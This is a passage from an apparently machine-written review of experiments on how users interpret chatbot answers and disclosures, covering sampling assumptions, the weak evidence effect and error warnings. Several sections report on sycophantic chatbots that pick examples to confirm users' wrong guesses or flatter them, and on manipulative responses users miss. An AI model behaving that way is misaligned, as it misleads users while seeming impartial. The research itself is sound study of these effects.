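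Hayes and colleagues also showed some students five animals that did not have plaxium blood, including a crow and a frog. As their model predicted, what students were told about how the examples were chosen made less difference once they had this direct evidence. Similarly, an answer that says which foods are low in vitamin K would leave readers with less to infer from what it omits, so a disclosure would have fewer mistaken inferences to correct.

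An extra example can make people more or less willing to draw a broad conclusion, depending on how they think it was chosen. Hayes and colleagues describe earlier work by Ransom, Perfors and Navarro, in which people learned that hawks had some property and then that eagles had it too. The second example made people more willing to extend the property to other animals if it came from a random process, but less willing if a helpful teacher had added it, presumably because a teacher who wanted to convey "all birds" would have picked something less like a hawk. A third green vegetable in the chatbot's list should likewise make a reader less willing to generalize if he thinks the chatbot is teaching him.

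The assumption also affects whether people keep looking. *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning*, by Lewis and Frank, describes an experiment in which children watched an adult activate one function of a toy. The children later discovered fewer of its other functions when the adult seemed to know the toy and to be teaching them about it than when the adult seemed to activate the function by accident. Those who thought they were being taught had inferred, reasonably but wrongly, that the adult would have shown them anything else worth knowing. A chatbot user who makes the same inference will be less likely to check for omissions, even if she would check a statement that looked doubtful.

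### A source that wants to win

In *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021) studied how people respond to weak evidence from a source that selects what to say in order to persuade. Suppose a prosecutor calls a single witness, whose evidence is circumstantial. Taken at face value, this should make a juror slightly more inclined to convict. But a juror who expects prosecutors to present their best evidence may show the weak evidence effect, concluding that there is nothing better and becoming less inclined to convict than before.

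To test their explanation, Barnett and colleagues invented the stick contest. Two contestants can see five sticks, each between one and nine inches long, and a judge can't. The judge has to decide whether the sticks are longer or shorter than five inches on average. One contestant wins a reward if the judge says "longer" and the other if the judge says "shorter". Each contestant reveals one stick, and the judge knows which answer each of them wants.

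Suppose the contestant who wants "longer" reveals a six-inch stick, and every length from one to nine inches was equally likely at the start. A judge who thinks the contestant picked the stick at random should put the chance of "longer" at 58%, since one of the five sticks is now known to be slightly above the midpoint. If the judge is instead certain it is the contestant's longest stick, the chance should be only 4%, because the other four must all be shorter than six inches.

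In the experiment, 723 people first predicted which stick from an example set each contestant would show, and 67% expected the contestants to show their strongest evidence first. Everyone then acted as judge, using a scale from 0 to 100 on which 50 was neutral. After seeing a weak stick, such as the six-inch one, the people who expected the strongest evidence first moved away from the contestant's side, to an average of 34.7, while the others stayed at 50.1.

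Both groups had read the same explanation of what the contestants wanted, but they disagreed about how someone with that motive would behave. Some who expected weaker evidence may have thought that a clever contestant would hold back the best stick to avoid looking biased. A notice that discloses a source's motive, such as a chatbot operator earning money from its product recommendations, would also leave readers to work out how that motive affects what they are shown. Recording only the average, a drop of about ten points, would have hidden the third of people who did not react.

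The first group also reacted far less than they should have if they were certain that the contestant showed the longest stick, which would justify an estimate of 4%. People who are only fairly confident of this should give an estimate somewhere between 4% and 58%, so the smaller reaction isn't necessarily a mistake.

Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that, because they measured people's expectations and did not assign them, the two groups may have differed in some other way, such as how hard they were thinking. Attention checks and the participants' written explanations make this less likely but don't exclude it. Their comparison of statistical models is also less decisive than the difference between the groups. The model that took each person's expectations into account fitted best, but the gap between its score and that of a model in which people mark down any evidence below some minimum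 strength was smaller than the standard error of either score.

Readers can also draw conclusions from what a source omits only if the source knows what it is leaving out. Barnett and colleagues describe a reference that says only that "James has very good handwriting". This is damning if the writer has worked with James and would surely mention his abilities if he had any, but it implies nothing about his other qualities if the writer has only seen a letter from him. A user who doubts that a chatbot knows much about a subject should therefore infer less from its omissions, even if she is sure it is trying to help.

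### Why a statement may have little effect

Some of the evidence is less clear than the widget experiment. In an influential 2007 study, Xu and Tenenbaum taught people a new word with three examples, all of the same narrow kind. Either a knowledgeable teacher pointed out all three, or the learner saw one and correctly guessed two more. Those taught by the teacher more often concluded that the word covered only the narrow kind. The effect was very large (Cohen's d = 1.49), but there were only 14 adults, and the data were compatible with values from 0.01 to 2.97.

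Lewis and Frank repeated the study five times, ending with a large, preregistered experiment. In their first attempt, which was online and had 195 people in the final analysis, the effect was only d = 0.17 and not statistically significant. Across all five, the effect was in the same direction as in the original study but much smaller.

The wording may partly explain the weak first result. The online instructions said "I will circle three of them for you", so participants had to work out that "I" was someone who knew the word and chose these three objects for a reason. The widget instructions explained who had chosen the examples, what that person had seen and why they made the choice. Lewis and Frank suspected that their online participants did not think of a teacher at all, so they added a picture of one in the next experiment.

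The exclusions may have mattered too. Lewis and Frank dropped 21 people whose own guesses fell outside the narrow kind, so that both groups had seen equivalent examples. But people who stick to the narrow kind when they are free to choose may already suspect that the word has a narrow meaning. Removing the others would make the two groups look more alike.

A reader also needs to know what the stated process would produce. In the rectangle game, learners who had first played the teacher showed all three patterns the model predicted, while the others showed only two. Shafto and colleagues found a larger gap in a third experiment, with 86 students. Learners saw what happened when somebody switched on one of three variables, and had to work out which variables caused which. Some results were surprising, such as when switching on the same variable again gave a different outcome. Only the students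 who had first chosen demonstrations for somebody else used the teacher's intentions to interpret these surprises. The suggested explanation is that working out a teacher's reasoning from scratch is demanding, whereas people who have taught can remember what they would have shown.

This could be a problem for disclosures about AI. Most people have taught someone and have some idea of what a lottery draw produces, but few have any experience of how a language model comes to name one food rather than another. Even a true and clear sentence about that process might not help them interpret the answer.

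It may be easier to show learners how examples were selected than to describe it. Shafto and colleagues describe a study by Xu and Denison in which infants, who could not have understood a written disclosure, watched someone draw balls from a box and could see whether that person was able to choose. The infants seemed surprised when a blindfolded person drew mostly rare balls, but much less surprised when the person could see into the box. Gweon, Tenenbaum and Schulz (2010) likewise report in *Infants consider both the sample and the sampling process in inductive generalization* that infants take account of how a sample was produced.

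Lewis and Frank also note that Navarro and colleagues found large differences between individuals in how strongly they assumed that examples came from the concept itself. Some inferences don't seem to depend on whether sampling is weak or strong. Bosch, in *Increasing Diversity of Contrast Examples Decreases Generalization from a Probabilistic Target Set*, found that people generalised a property less when the contrasting examples were more varied, and that this effect did not change between the two kinds of sampling. As the earlier calculations showed, this need not mean that people ignored the statement about how the examples were chosen.

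Timing and vividness probably matter too, though these experiments give little evidence about them. In the widget experiment, people read the statement alongside the examples, just before making their judgments, with little else to think about. Chatbot users may have seen a notice for months before they get an answer where it matters. People also don't have strong feelings about the length of a line, so the examples didn't distract them from the statement. If an answer included a frightening story about one patient, a note that the case was unusual might have much less influence.

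### What carries over to a conversation

In the widget experiment, the statement changed how people used the examples without giving them any reason to doubt that the three lines belonged to widgets. A sampling disclosure would need to do the same, and the result shows that this is possible. But the effect may not be the same size for chatbot users, because learners in the experiments faced a far simpler problem than most questions people ask a chatbot.

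*Sampling assumptions*, an online textbook chapter, points out that the rectangle game practically fixes the possible answers. The learner knows the answer is a rectangle, and the teacher knows that the learner knows. In most real teaching, the two sides don't share a list of possible answers. Ouyang and Frank saw the consequences when they asked 39 people to write examples that would teach a friend simple rules about text, then showed the examples to new learners. When the rule was that the text must be exactly five digits, some learners decided the digits also had to be in increasing order, presumably because of examples such as 12345. The teachers may have typed that sequence only because it was easy, but a learner who thinks every feature of an example is deliberate will look for a reason behind it.

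A chatbot's answer has many more features of this kind, such as the order of a list, its length and the detail on each item. If a disclosure covers only the choice of examples, readers could still find meaning in the other features. For instance, if a chatbot lists kale first, the man on warfarin may think kale is the food to worry about most.

In a conversation, the user can also choose some of the examples. If the man asks whether kale is high in vitamin K, then spinach, then broccoli, he gets three correct answers and ends up with the same three foods as before. But because he chose them himself, like the students who clicked on their own points in the rectangle game, he learns little from them about what else is on the list. If he asks for a list and then asks about other foods himself, some of the final examples come from him and some from the chatbot. A notice about how the chatbot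 picks examples would apply only to the ones it picked, and he would have to remember which those were.

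## Experiments that tell or show users how an AI answer was produced

The man who asks about kale, spinach and broccoli one at a time can remember that he chose them, but a user is less likely to notice when a chatbot chooses the examples based on a guess she has just typed. Batista and Griffiths studied this case in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, with a mathematical argument and an experiment. They don't report telling participants how the chatbot chose its examples, so the experiment shows how people respond without a disclosure but can't show whether one works.

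### A chatbot that picks examples to fit a guess

The experiment adapts a puzzle that the psychologist Wason published in 1960. People see the numbers 2-4-6 and try to discover the rule behind them by proposing other sequences and being told whether they fit. Most people propose sequences that match their guess. For example, someone who suspects "increasing even numbers" tries 8-10-12, hears that it fits and becomes more confident, although Wason's rule was "increasing numbers".

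Batista and Griffiths changed the rule to "all three numbers must be even" and had a chatbot running on GPT-5.1-Chat supply the sequences. In each of three rounds, the 557 participants saw a sequence, typed their best guess at the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct. The chatbot's instructions differed between groups.

| How the chatbot picked the next sequence | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
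|---|---|---|
| At random from even numbers, whatever the guess | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the guess (2-8-14 for "increases by 2") | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the guess (8-10-12 for "increases by 2") | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| By default, with no instructions about picking | 5.9% | +5.4 |

For a fifth group, the chatbot had instructions to praise people's thinking but none about how to pick sequences. In that group, 11.8% found the rule, so adding praise to the default chatbot doesn't seem to have made people less likely to find it.

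Random sequences did more to make people doubt wrong guesses than to help them find the right rule. Seven in ten people who saw them still didn't find it, but average confidence in the group fell by 57 points, so many of them must have realised that they didn't know the rule. Among users of the default chatbot, 94% were wrong, and average confidence rose slightly.

The comparison between random sequences and the default chatbot was exploratory, not one of the preregistered hypotheses. But the gap in discovery rates is 23.6 percentage points, and the data are compatible with a gap of 13 to 34 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Some preregistered comparisons were weaker. More people found the rule when the chatbot contradicted their guesses than when it confirmed them, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Batista and Griffiths also call the default chatbot equivalent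 to the confirming one, but for discovery they allowed a margin of 11.9 points either way, which is wide given that only 5.9% of the default group found the rule.

More people also dropped out of the random group, where 16.1% never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the group whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. The difference in drop-out probably doesn't explain the results. If everyone who left the random group had kept their original confidence, the average fall in confidence would still have been about 48 points. If a fifth of the group had left without naming a final rule, and all of them would have got it wrong, the discovery rate would still have been about 24%. The drop-out may be a bad sign for products, though, because it suggests that people are quicker to abandon a source that keeps unsettling them. Batista and Griffiths cite earlier research in which people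 rated sycophantic answers higher and were keener to use the system again.

### Why examples that fit a guess make people surer

In an example with invented figures, a user is weighing two rules for sequences of numbers up to 100. The narrow rule, "three consecutive even numbers in order", fits 48 sequences. The broad rule, "any three even numbers", is the true one and fits 125,000, counting repeats and different orders. After seeing 2-4-6, she gives the narrow rule an 80% chance. She then types in whichever rule comes to mind, which is the narrow one 80% of the time. The chatbot picks a random sequence that fits the rule she typed, perhaps 8-10-12. If she thinks this sequence came from the true rule, she becomes almost certain of the narrow rule, because the sequence is about 2,600 times as probable under it as under the broad one. The other 20% of the time, she types the broad rule, sees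 something like 40-6-18 and correctly rejects the narrow one.

Out of a hundred such users, about eighty become certain of the wrong rule and twenty of the right one. On average they believe in the narrow rule exactly as strongly as before they consulted the chatbot. Batista and Griffiths prove that this holds in general:

E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

d₀ is what the user saw at the start, d₁ is the chatbot's example, and p(h | …) is how strongly she believes hypothesis h after seeing them. E is the average over the guesses she might type and the examples she might get back. Each user grows more confident as the examples accumulate, but the group as a whole gets no closer to the truth. An unbiased chatbot would ignore her guess and draw its examples from the real rule. Nearly all of the hundred users would then see an example like 40-6-18 and give up the narrow rule.

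The argument assumes only that the user is mistaken about sampling, not that she is vain or wants confirmation, and a disclosure could correct that mistake. If she knew that the chatbot always worked from her guess, she would see that typing the narrow rule would produce something like 8-10-12 whichever rule was true. She should then stay at 80%. So if the default chatbot does pick examples this way, a perfectly effective notice should have eliminated the 5.4-point rise in confidence.

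But it wouldn't have helped anyone find the rule. A user can't learn what else the rule might be from examples that would fit her guess in any case, even if she knows they were picked that way. She would have to ask for a sequence that breaks her guess, or the company would have to change how the chatbot picks. Similarly, Chandra and colleagues' informed user learned to discount agreement but could learn nothing from a bot that always agreed.

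The user in this argument assumes strong sampling, meaning that she takes the sequences to be random draws from the real rule. The pedagogical assumption, that the sequences were chosen to teach her, would also mislead her. If her guess were wrong, a teacher who knew the rule and had just read the guess would show her a sequence that didn't fit it, such as 2-8-14, so she would take another sequence that did fit as a sign that she was right. Both assumptions predict rising confidence, so the experiment can't show which one people made.

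### What people expect from an AI, and what they notice

People seem to expect information from an AI even when they would take the same question, put to a person, as a request for comfort. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, showed crowdworkers 50 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are in the wrong. One group imagined asking an AI the question, and information was the main expectation in 46% of their responses, compared with 32% when another group judged what the asker was seeking from people. For statements written to seek reassurance, the figures were 42% and 6%.

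However, the two groups answered different questions. One said what they would *expect* from an AI, and the other said what the asker was *seeking*. Someone can want sympathy but expect a list of tips. In a separate task, Cheng and colleagues asked both groups about the writer's intent and changed only whether the text was called "a message" or "a user message to an AI". The AI label again made people more likely to see a request for information or practical help. This fairer comparison suggests that the difference in questions doesn't explain the whole gap.

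The pedagogical assumption includes both expecting information and supposing that somebody chose it with the recipient in mind. The expectation of information alone could make flattery more misleading. If a friend assures a user that she did nothing wrong, she may put it down to kindness, but she could treat the same sentence from an AI as an impartial assessment. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier work in which sycophantic AI had a worse influence on people who thought AI was objective. They also asked several language models to describe what the user wanted, and the models' average score for seeking validation was above 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1. A chatbot may therefore offer reassurance to someone who reads it as analysis.

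Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, showed 34 people eleven scenarios, each with a manipulative response and a neutral one. Participants readily objected to invasions of privacy, commercial agendas and an overconfident tone. They often missed flattery, politeness and wordiness or considered them normal for a chatbot, especially if they were concentrating on a task or doubted their own judgment. A few preferred the manipulative response because it was comforting or convenient. Ordinary users probably notice less than these participants did, because they have no neutral response for comparison. A biased selection of true examples is even harder to spot, because it needn't sound flattering.

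### Describing an AI's motives

Telling people why a chatbot responds as it does can change what they believe about it. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues (2023) had 310 people talk to a mental health chatbot for about half an hour and decide whether they would recommend it to a friend. Before the conversation, one group read that the chatbot cared about their well-being, another that it was manipulative and would try to deceive them, and a third that it had no motives. All three groups used the same two chatbots. Half of the participants talked to one based on GPT-3, an early language model, and half talked to a version of ELIZA, a simple rule-based program from the 1960s.

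With GPT-3, average agreement that the chatbot was trustworthy was 5.13 out of 7 in the "caring" group, 4.59 in the "no motives" group and 3.81 in the "manipulative" group. Cohen's d between the "caring" and "manipulative" groups works out at about 0.8, which is large for a short description. The warning of manipulation lowered trust but had little effect on how people rated the advice. The "manipulative" group rated the advice's effectiveness at 3.58, compared with 3.65 in the "no motives" group, and was about as willing to recommend the chatbot.

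According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 88% of the people who read that the chatbot was caring believed it, while fewer than half of those who read that it was manipulative did. The caring description must have been less convincing for ELIZA, whose users rated its empathy at only 1.96 out of 7 even after reading it. None of the descriptions had a detectable effect on trust in ELIZA, which averaged close to 2 in all three groups. ELIZA repeats itself and talks nonsense, so a description has little room to change users' opinions of it. A modern chatbot's fluent answers give readers fewer clues for judging it, so a statement about its motives or how it produced an answer might matter more to them, although one comparison between two old systems is weak evidence for this.

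People who concluded that GPT-3 was manipulative trusted it far less than people who concluded that it cared (average ratings of 2.38 and 5.17). We can't tell from these averages whether the beliefs affected trust, because the experimenters assigned the descriptions people received but not the conclusions they drew. A bad conversation could have caused both the suspicion and the low rating.

The same problem affects a finding about the conversations themselves. MIT News describes a feedback loop in which people's beliefs affected how they wrote, which affected how the chatbot replied. The paper's supplementary data support this mainly for people who thought GPT-3 was manipulative. Their messages and its replies both became more negative as the conversation went on. When people thought it was caring, its replies became slightly more positive by one of two measures, and their own messages didn't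 change reliably. Still, unless a study fixes the answers in advance, a notice could plausibly change them as well as how people read them, because a user who thinks a chatbot is hiding something will ask different questions.

Of the experiments with real chatbots, this one came closest to manipulating the pedagogical assumption, since being told "it cares about your well-being" gives people a reason to think the chatbot picks its words to help. But the participants only rated the chatbot and did not report what they inferred from something it left out. Liu, one of the researchers, thinks the negative description may have made people form their own opinion and become more suspicious in general. Such suspicion would apply to everything the chatbot said, whereas a sampling disclosure should weaken only particular inferences.

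### Showing more than one answer

A company can show people another answer from a chatbot instead of telling them that it could have answered differently. In one experiment, 252 people read one, two or three passages about which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Some passages gave the correct answer, the United Kingdom, and others gave Germany. The researchers based the passages on ChatGPT's answers from September 2023, when it ran on GPT-3.5, and edited them to differ either in the main answer and the accompanying details or only in wording.

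Disagreement between passages lowered people's opinion of the AI's ability, though by less than a fifth of a standard deviation. The researchers also report that disagreement improved comprehension, which they measured with three questions about the content. This result is less sure, because average scores were similar whether or not the passages agreed, and the benefit appeared only after statistical adjustment. Passages disagreed only when some were right and others wrong, so it is hard to separate the effect of disagreement from the effect of how many passages were right. The researchers also marked "Germany" wrong even if every passage the person had read gave that answer.

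How people used the answers is more informative. The researchers had asked everyone the Nobel question beforehand, so they could count how many people dropped their own answer for the AI's. The counts below leave out people who saw one passage for each country, because the AI had no majority answer in that case.

| Before reading | All passages agreed | Two passages against one |
|---|---|---|
| Reader was right, the AI's main answer was wrong | 18 of 19 switched | 11 of 16 switched |
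| Reader was wrong, the AI's main answer was right | 36 of 38 switched | 27 of 38 switched |

Disagreement reduced the share of people who switched from a right answer to a wrong one from 95% to around 70%, and it reduced switching from wrong answers to right ones by about the same amount. The groups are small, but there is no sign that people could tell when to keep their own answer. They became more cautious overall, which helps only if the AI is wrong often enough. If each passage had an independent 90% chance of being right, the majority in a two-to-one split would be right 90% of the time, and resisting it would usually be a mistake.

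Many readers counted how many passages gave the same answer. One was confident about Germany because it "came out twice out of the three passages". Agreement among three answers from one model is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent witnesses, because the model's answers can share the same error. If the training text contains a popular misconception, the model may give the same wrong answer every time, which readers could mistake for confirmation.

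Omissions raise the same difficulty. In the earlier drug example, a random list would miss a real fourth side effect 25% of the time, which left the reader's estimate that one exists at 20%. Suppose she now sees a second list that doesn't mention one either. If it is a fresh random draw, both lists would miss a real effect only 6.25% of the time, and her estimate should fall to 5.9%. If it is the first list reworded, her estimate should stay at 20%. Showing several answers can therefore strengthen the belief that nothing is missing, even if the answers aren't independent.

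Before the main experiment, the researchers compared 60 pairs of ChatGPT responses and found that the most common difference was rewording. Pairs that gave the same main answer but supported it with different details matter more for the pedagogical assumption. Asked about Americans and coffee, for example, ChatGPT described a morning ritual in one response and the history of the American Revolution in another. A reader who saw both would learn that neither included everything worth mentioning. The main experiment didn't include this kind of pair, so it tested whether disagreement affects belief in the stated answer, but not what people infer from what an answer leaves out.

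### Telling compared with showing

A sentence such as "this is one of many answers the system could have given" leaves readers to guess how much the other answers would differ and whether the differences matter for their question. That is hard for anyone who doesn't know how a language model works. Showing a second answer removes some of the guesswork. If the man on warfarin sees one list with kale, spinach and broccoli and another that includes natto, he can tell that the first was incomplete without knowing anything about sampling.

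A user may misunderstand why the lists differ. Some people in the Nobel experiment thought that the AI had become confused by conflicting sources, and others thought that it worked from a database. Both explanations suggest a fault in this one answer, but the system would produce variation on any question. A sentence saying so could correct the misunderstanding, so telling and showing may work better together. The Nobel experiment combined them to some extent, because everyone who got several passages also got an explanation of why. Nobody seems to have compared the effect of the sentence alone with that of a second answer alone.

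Showing users several answers also requires more reading than telling them how an answer was produced. The researchers estimated how their results would change with the AI's accuracy, and three passages lowered comprehension at almost every level they tried, perhaps because people skimmed. They recommend showing two answers from a weaker model and only one when a model is right more than 90% of the time. That recommendation is based on the adjusted comprehension scores and a single trivia question. It also considers only accuracy, but two perfectly accurate lists could still leave out different things, which would make a second answer useful.

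A notice could also disclose what the model assumed about the user. Cheng and colleagues suggest showing people these assumptions and letting them override them. For example, a reply about a quarrel might carry the notice "this answer assumes that you are looking for reassurance", which would give the user a specific reason to ask what a less kind reply would have mentioned. Such statements may have some basis in how the model works, because adjusting the internal patterns associated with them made the models more or less sycophantic, but Cheng and colleagues don't claim that the statements describe what the model believes. They also found that asking a model to state its assumptions first could make its reply more sycophantic, so adding this notice might change the answers it was meant to explain.

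## Experiments that measure trust and credibility after a general error warning

Most chatbot users see only a one-line warning about mistakes, not a second answer or a list of the model's assumptions about them. To test such warnings, researchers have usually shown everyone the same finished text, added a warning for some people, and asked everyone how credible the text and its source seem. Participants don't talk to a live chatbot, so the warning can change how they judge the text but not the text itself.

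### A warning about a sunscreen chatbot

In October 2023, researchers asked 508 German adults to imagine that a friend wanted advice about buying sunscreen with nanoparticles. They read a chat in which a fictional chatbot called ChatAI correctly explained what nanoparticles are for and what health risks they might carry. One randomly chosen group also read a notice that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and that the quality of its answers might suffer. Everyone then rated how trustworthy and objective ChatAI seemed and how credible its information was.

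The researchers preregistered a Cohen's f of 0.15, a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between the two groups, as the smallest effect that would matter to them. The table shows f for the notice and for three things participants reported about themselves.

| Rating | Notice | Attitude to chatbots | How often they use chatbots | Attitude to nanoparticles in sunscreen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | 0.07 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
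| Credibility | 0.06 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Objectivity | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.27 |

The notice lowered all three ratings slightly. Only the drop in objectivity was statistically significant, and the researchers dismissed it because it was below their threshold. They conclude that the notice did not affect these perceptions "at all", which is a little too strong. By a rough calculation from their published statistics, the data are compatible with an f of up to about 0.16 for trustworthiness, 0.15 for credibility and 0.18 for objectivity. The experiment therefore almost rules out an effect large enough to matter to the researchers.

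Participants' ratings of ChatAI differed far more by their attitudes to chatbots than by whether they saw the notice. However, participants reported these attitudes after reading the chat and rating ChatAI, so those who liked the answer may have reported a more favorable opinion of chatbots in general. This could have inflated the differences associated with attitude, though the true differences would have to be several times smaller than the measured ones to match the effect of the notice.

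ChatAI's information was correct, so the people who kept trusting it made no mistake. An ideal notice would make readers doubt wrong answers without reducing their trust in right ones, and it would have shown no effect in this experiment. The notice did little to change people's general opinion of the chatbot, but the experiment didn't test whether they would have caught an error.

### Longer notices about strengths and limitations

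*Perceptions of AI in Science Communication* (Henestrosa, 2025) includes three experiments with more detailed notices, which Henestrosa ran with Joachim Kimmerle. Participants read a short introduction to AI that writes text, then an article supposedly written by such a system, alone or with a human. All the introductions defined the technology, and some also described its strengths, its limitations or both.

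In the first experiment, in November 2021, 341 German speakers read an introduction about either the AI's limitations or its strengths, then two excerpts about climate change. Both groups found the excerpts about equally credible. Writing style mattered much more. An excerpt with words such as "catastrophic" and "terrifying" scored almost a full point lower on a seven-point scale than a neutral excerpt with the same facts. The comparison somewhat favours style, because each person could contrast the two excerpts but read only one introduction.

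The second experiment contains the clearest case of a warning lowering a rating. In July 2022, 409 Americans read an article about the harm done by fat-shaming. When the byline named an automated text generator as the only author, people who had read about AI's limitations rated the source about 0.4 standard deviations lower than people who had read only a definition. (The paper describes this as contradicting its hypothesis, but the averages differ in the predicted direction.) The difference in the article's own credibility rating was smaller, with an average of 5.10 compared with 5.35, and was not significant.

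When the byline added that a human had checked and revised the article, the warning lowered neither rating. Readers may have felt that the human had dealt with the problems the warning described. This is uncertain, because Henestrosa and Kimmerle had to exclude the many people in that condition who misremembered who had written the article, which left the groups uneven.

In 2024, Metzger and colleagues compared notices about a chatbot's limitations with an authoritative writing style in a study of 594 participants. According to Henestrosa and Kimmerle's summary, telling people about the limitations beforehand had no effect on their trust.

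### Unread, too general or already known

Many participants paid little attention to the notices. In the sunscreen experiment, 55% failed a question about whether they had received information on ChatAI's data sources. Henestrosa and Kimmerle asked their question immediately after people had read the introduction, and 284 of 657 people in the first experiment got it wrong. Some of them had probably read it properly. The question was whether the text emphasised the AI's strengths or its weaknesses, and people tended to mistake the plain definition for praise. The third experiment used a fairer test, in which people picked the two statements they had just read from a list of four, and 154 people failed it.

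Inattention doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, since the sunscreen researchers repeated their analysis without the people who failed the check and again found no significant effect. But this evidence is limited, because only about 229 people remained, and a sample of that size has roughly a 60% chance of detecting an f of 0.15. Also, to pass the check, people who had seen the notice had to remember it, while the others only had to realise that they hadn't seen one, so the analysis may have compared careful readers with a more mixed group. Henestrosa and Kimmerle's results are stronger evidence. They kept only people who had answered correctly, and the effects on how credible the text seemed were still small.

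People might also stop noticing a warning they have seen hundreds of times. Such habituation can't explain much in these experiments, because the notices were new to the participants. Even in August 2024, only 158 of the 512 people in the third experiment said they had ever used a large language model. Habituation could matter a good deal for people who use ChatGPT every day, and a warning may affect them even less than it affected the participants.

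Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, reports signs of "banner blindness", the habit of ignoring anything that looks like a standard banner. In this small study, 52 people read short texts about finance, medicine and AI. Some texts had a disclaimer at the top, some had one at the end in ordinary or bold type, and some had none. After each text, people rated from 1 to 5 how much the disclaimer had influenced their opinion. Among the AI texts, those with a disclaimer at the top had the lowest average rating of the four conditions, 3.11. But those with no disclaimer averaged 3.12, so people reported a moderate influence from a disclaimer that wasn't there. These ratings can't show whether anyone looked at the banner. Eye-tracking could, and following the same users for months could show whether they look less over time, but none of these studies did either.

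A general warning is also hard to act on. Someone who learns that ChatAI's answers may have quality problems still can't tell whether the sentence about nanoparticles has one. The sunscreen researchers suspect that their notice was too generic, and cite earlier research in which specific warnings worked better. Henestrosa and Kimmerle's notices were more detailed; for instance, they explained that language models have no real understanding. But these details applied equally to any AI-written text, so they didn't help readers judge the one they were reading.

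A notice about preprints, which are scientific papers that other scientists have not yet reviewed, seems to have had more effect. Wingen and colleagues found in 2022 that people judged the credibility of research more critically after a warning that it came from a preprint. Like the line under a chatbot's answer, that warning doesn't identify a particular error, but readers learn from it that this paper has not yet passed a check that others have. The chatbot's line is the same for its best and worst answers. In a 2019 study, Spence and colleagues made people suspicious about the accuracy of a robot that delivered the news, and those people then found the news less credible and were less inclined to act on it. Arousing suspicion is probably a stronger treatment than advising people to check important information.

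A warning also adds little for readers who already know the information in it. If a reader expects one answer in ten to be wrong, a notice that answers can be wrong should not change her estimate. In a survey of the German population that Henestrosa and Kimmerle published in 2024, 56% knew that statements by a language-generating AI can be incorrect, so the other 44% could have learned something from a warning. The share who know this is probably higher now. In the same survey, 47% believed that language models had learned to understand language as a human does, so a notice that the models lack real understanding should have surprised many people.

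The sunscreen experiment allows a rough test of this explanation. If prior knowledge made the notice redundant, the notice should have had more effect on people who knew little about chatbots. The researchers found no significant differences of this kind. They had also expected people who felt well informed about chatbots to be more critical of ChatAI, but those people rated it slightly higher. People who feel well informed may not know how often a chatbot is wrong, so a better test would ask people to estimate the error rate before they saw the notice.

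The most promising of these explanations seems to be that the warnings are too general. It fits the preprint result, and it would apply even to people who read the notice carefully and hadn't known that AI makes mistakes. But none of these experiments varied only how specific the warning was, so this is a judgement about plausibility.

### Whether a warning can raise trust by looking honest

Some researchers suspect that a chatbot, like a person, can seem more trustworthy when it admits a weakness. Todkar calls this a "transparency paradox". The idea comes mainly from participants' written comments. One participant wrote that the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence in the information. People do sometimes react this way, but a few comments can't show how common the reaction is.

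The ratings in that study don't show that disclaimers raise trust. The disclaimer's position had no significant effect on how much people said it influenced them. Average trust in the AI texts was 3.84 out of 5, but that figure combines texts with and without a disclaimer, and Todkar doesn't report a comparison between the two.

Henestrosa and Kimmerle's third experiment is a better test because it had more participants and included a group who saw no notice. In August 2024, 512 German-speaking adults read an article that GPT-4 had written about social media and mental health. The byline credited either an AI alone or a human working with AI. The table shows the average ratings of the source's credibility on a seven-point scale.

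| Introduction | AI alone | Human with AI help |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.25 | 5.06 |
| Definition only | 5.15 | 5.67 |
| Definition and strengths | 5.54 | 5.73 |
| Definition and limitations | 5.66 | 5.59 |
| Definition, strengths and limitations | 5.24 | 5.47 |

People who read about the limitations rated the source's credibility about 0.4 points higher than people who read a bare definition or nothing, a statistically significant difference of roughly 0.3 standard deviations. A warning meant to make people more careful should have the opposite effect. *Always Check Important Information!*, a preprint of the same research, reports higher "credibility ratings" in its abstract, but the significant increase was in the credibility of the source. The notices had no clear effect on how credible people found the article.

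Honesty doesn't explain the rest of the table very well. The introduction about strengths mentioned no limitations, yet it raised the ratings by about as much as the one about limitations. The introduction that covered both was arguably the most honest, but it raised them by only about 0.1 points. Henestrosa and Kimmerle suggest that readers may treat any extra information about an unfamiliar technology as a sign of credibility. That would explain why the strengths and limitations introductions each raised the ratings, but the introduction with both contained the most information and should then have had the largest effect.

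Some of the increase may come from how the experiment filtered participants. It excluded people who forgot what the introduction had told them, so everyone left in the groups with an introduction had paid attention. People without an introduction faced no such test. If attentive readers give higher ratings, for instance because they take more interest in the article, the groups with an introduction would score higher even if the introduction had no effect. This can't be the only reason, because readers of the bare definition also had to pass the test, and when the byline named an AI alone, they gave slightly lower ratings than people who saw no introduction.

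Henestrosa and Kimmerle also cite a 2003 study by Dzindolet and colleagues, in which people who were told why an automated decision aid might make mistakes trusted it more and relied on it more, even when this was unwarranted. This is stronger evidence that candour about errors can backfire, because it includes reliance as well as ratings. But an explanation might reassure people by making the errors seem understandable and easy to spot. A chatbot's standard notice that it "can make mistakes" gives no explanation, so it may not reassure people in the same way.

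Researchers could test the honesty idea more directly with a scale they already use. The trustworthiness scale in the sunscreen experiment draws on a theory with three components: expertise, integrity and benevolence (goodwill towards the reader). A warning should raise integrity ratings if it looks honest and lower expertise ratings if people take it seriously. If both happen, the overall score will hardly change. The sunscreen researchers report only the overall score among their main results, so their small effect could reflect no real change or two opposite changes that nearly cancel out.

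### Inferences that a rating doesn't capture

In the sunscreen experiment, people who found ChatAI objective also tended to find it trustworthy and its information credible. Together, objectivity ratings and the notice accounted for about 70% of the variation in trustworthiness and 65% in credibility. People seem to have answered most of the questions based on one general impression of the chatbot.

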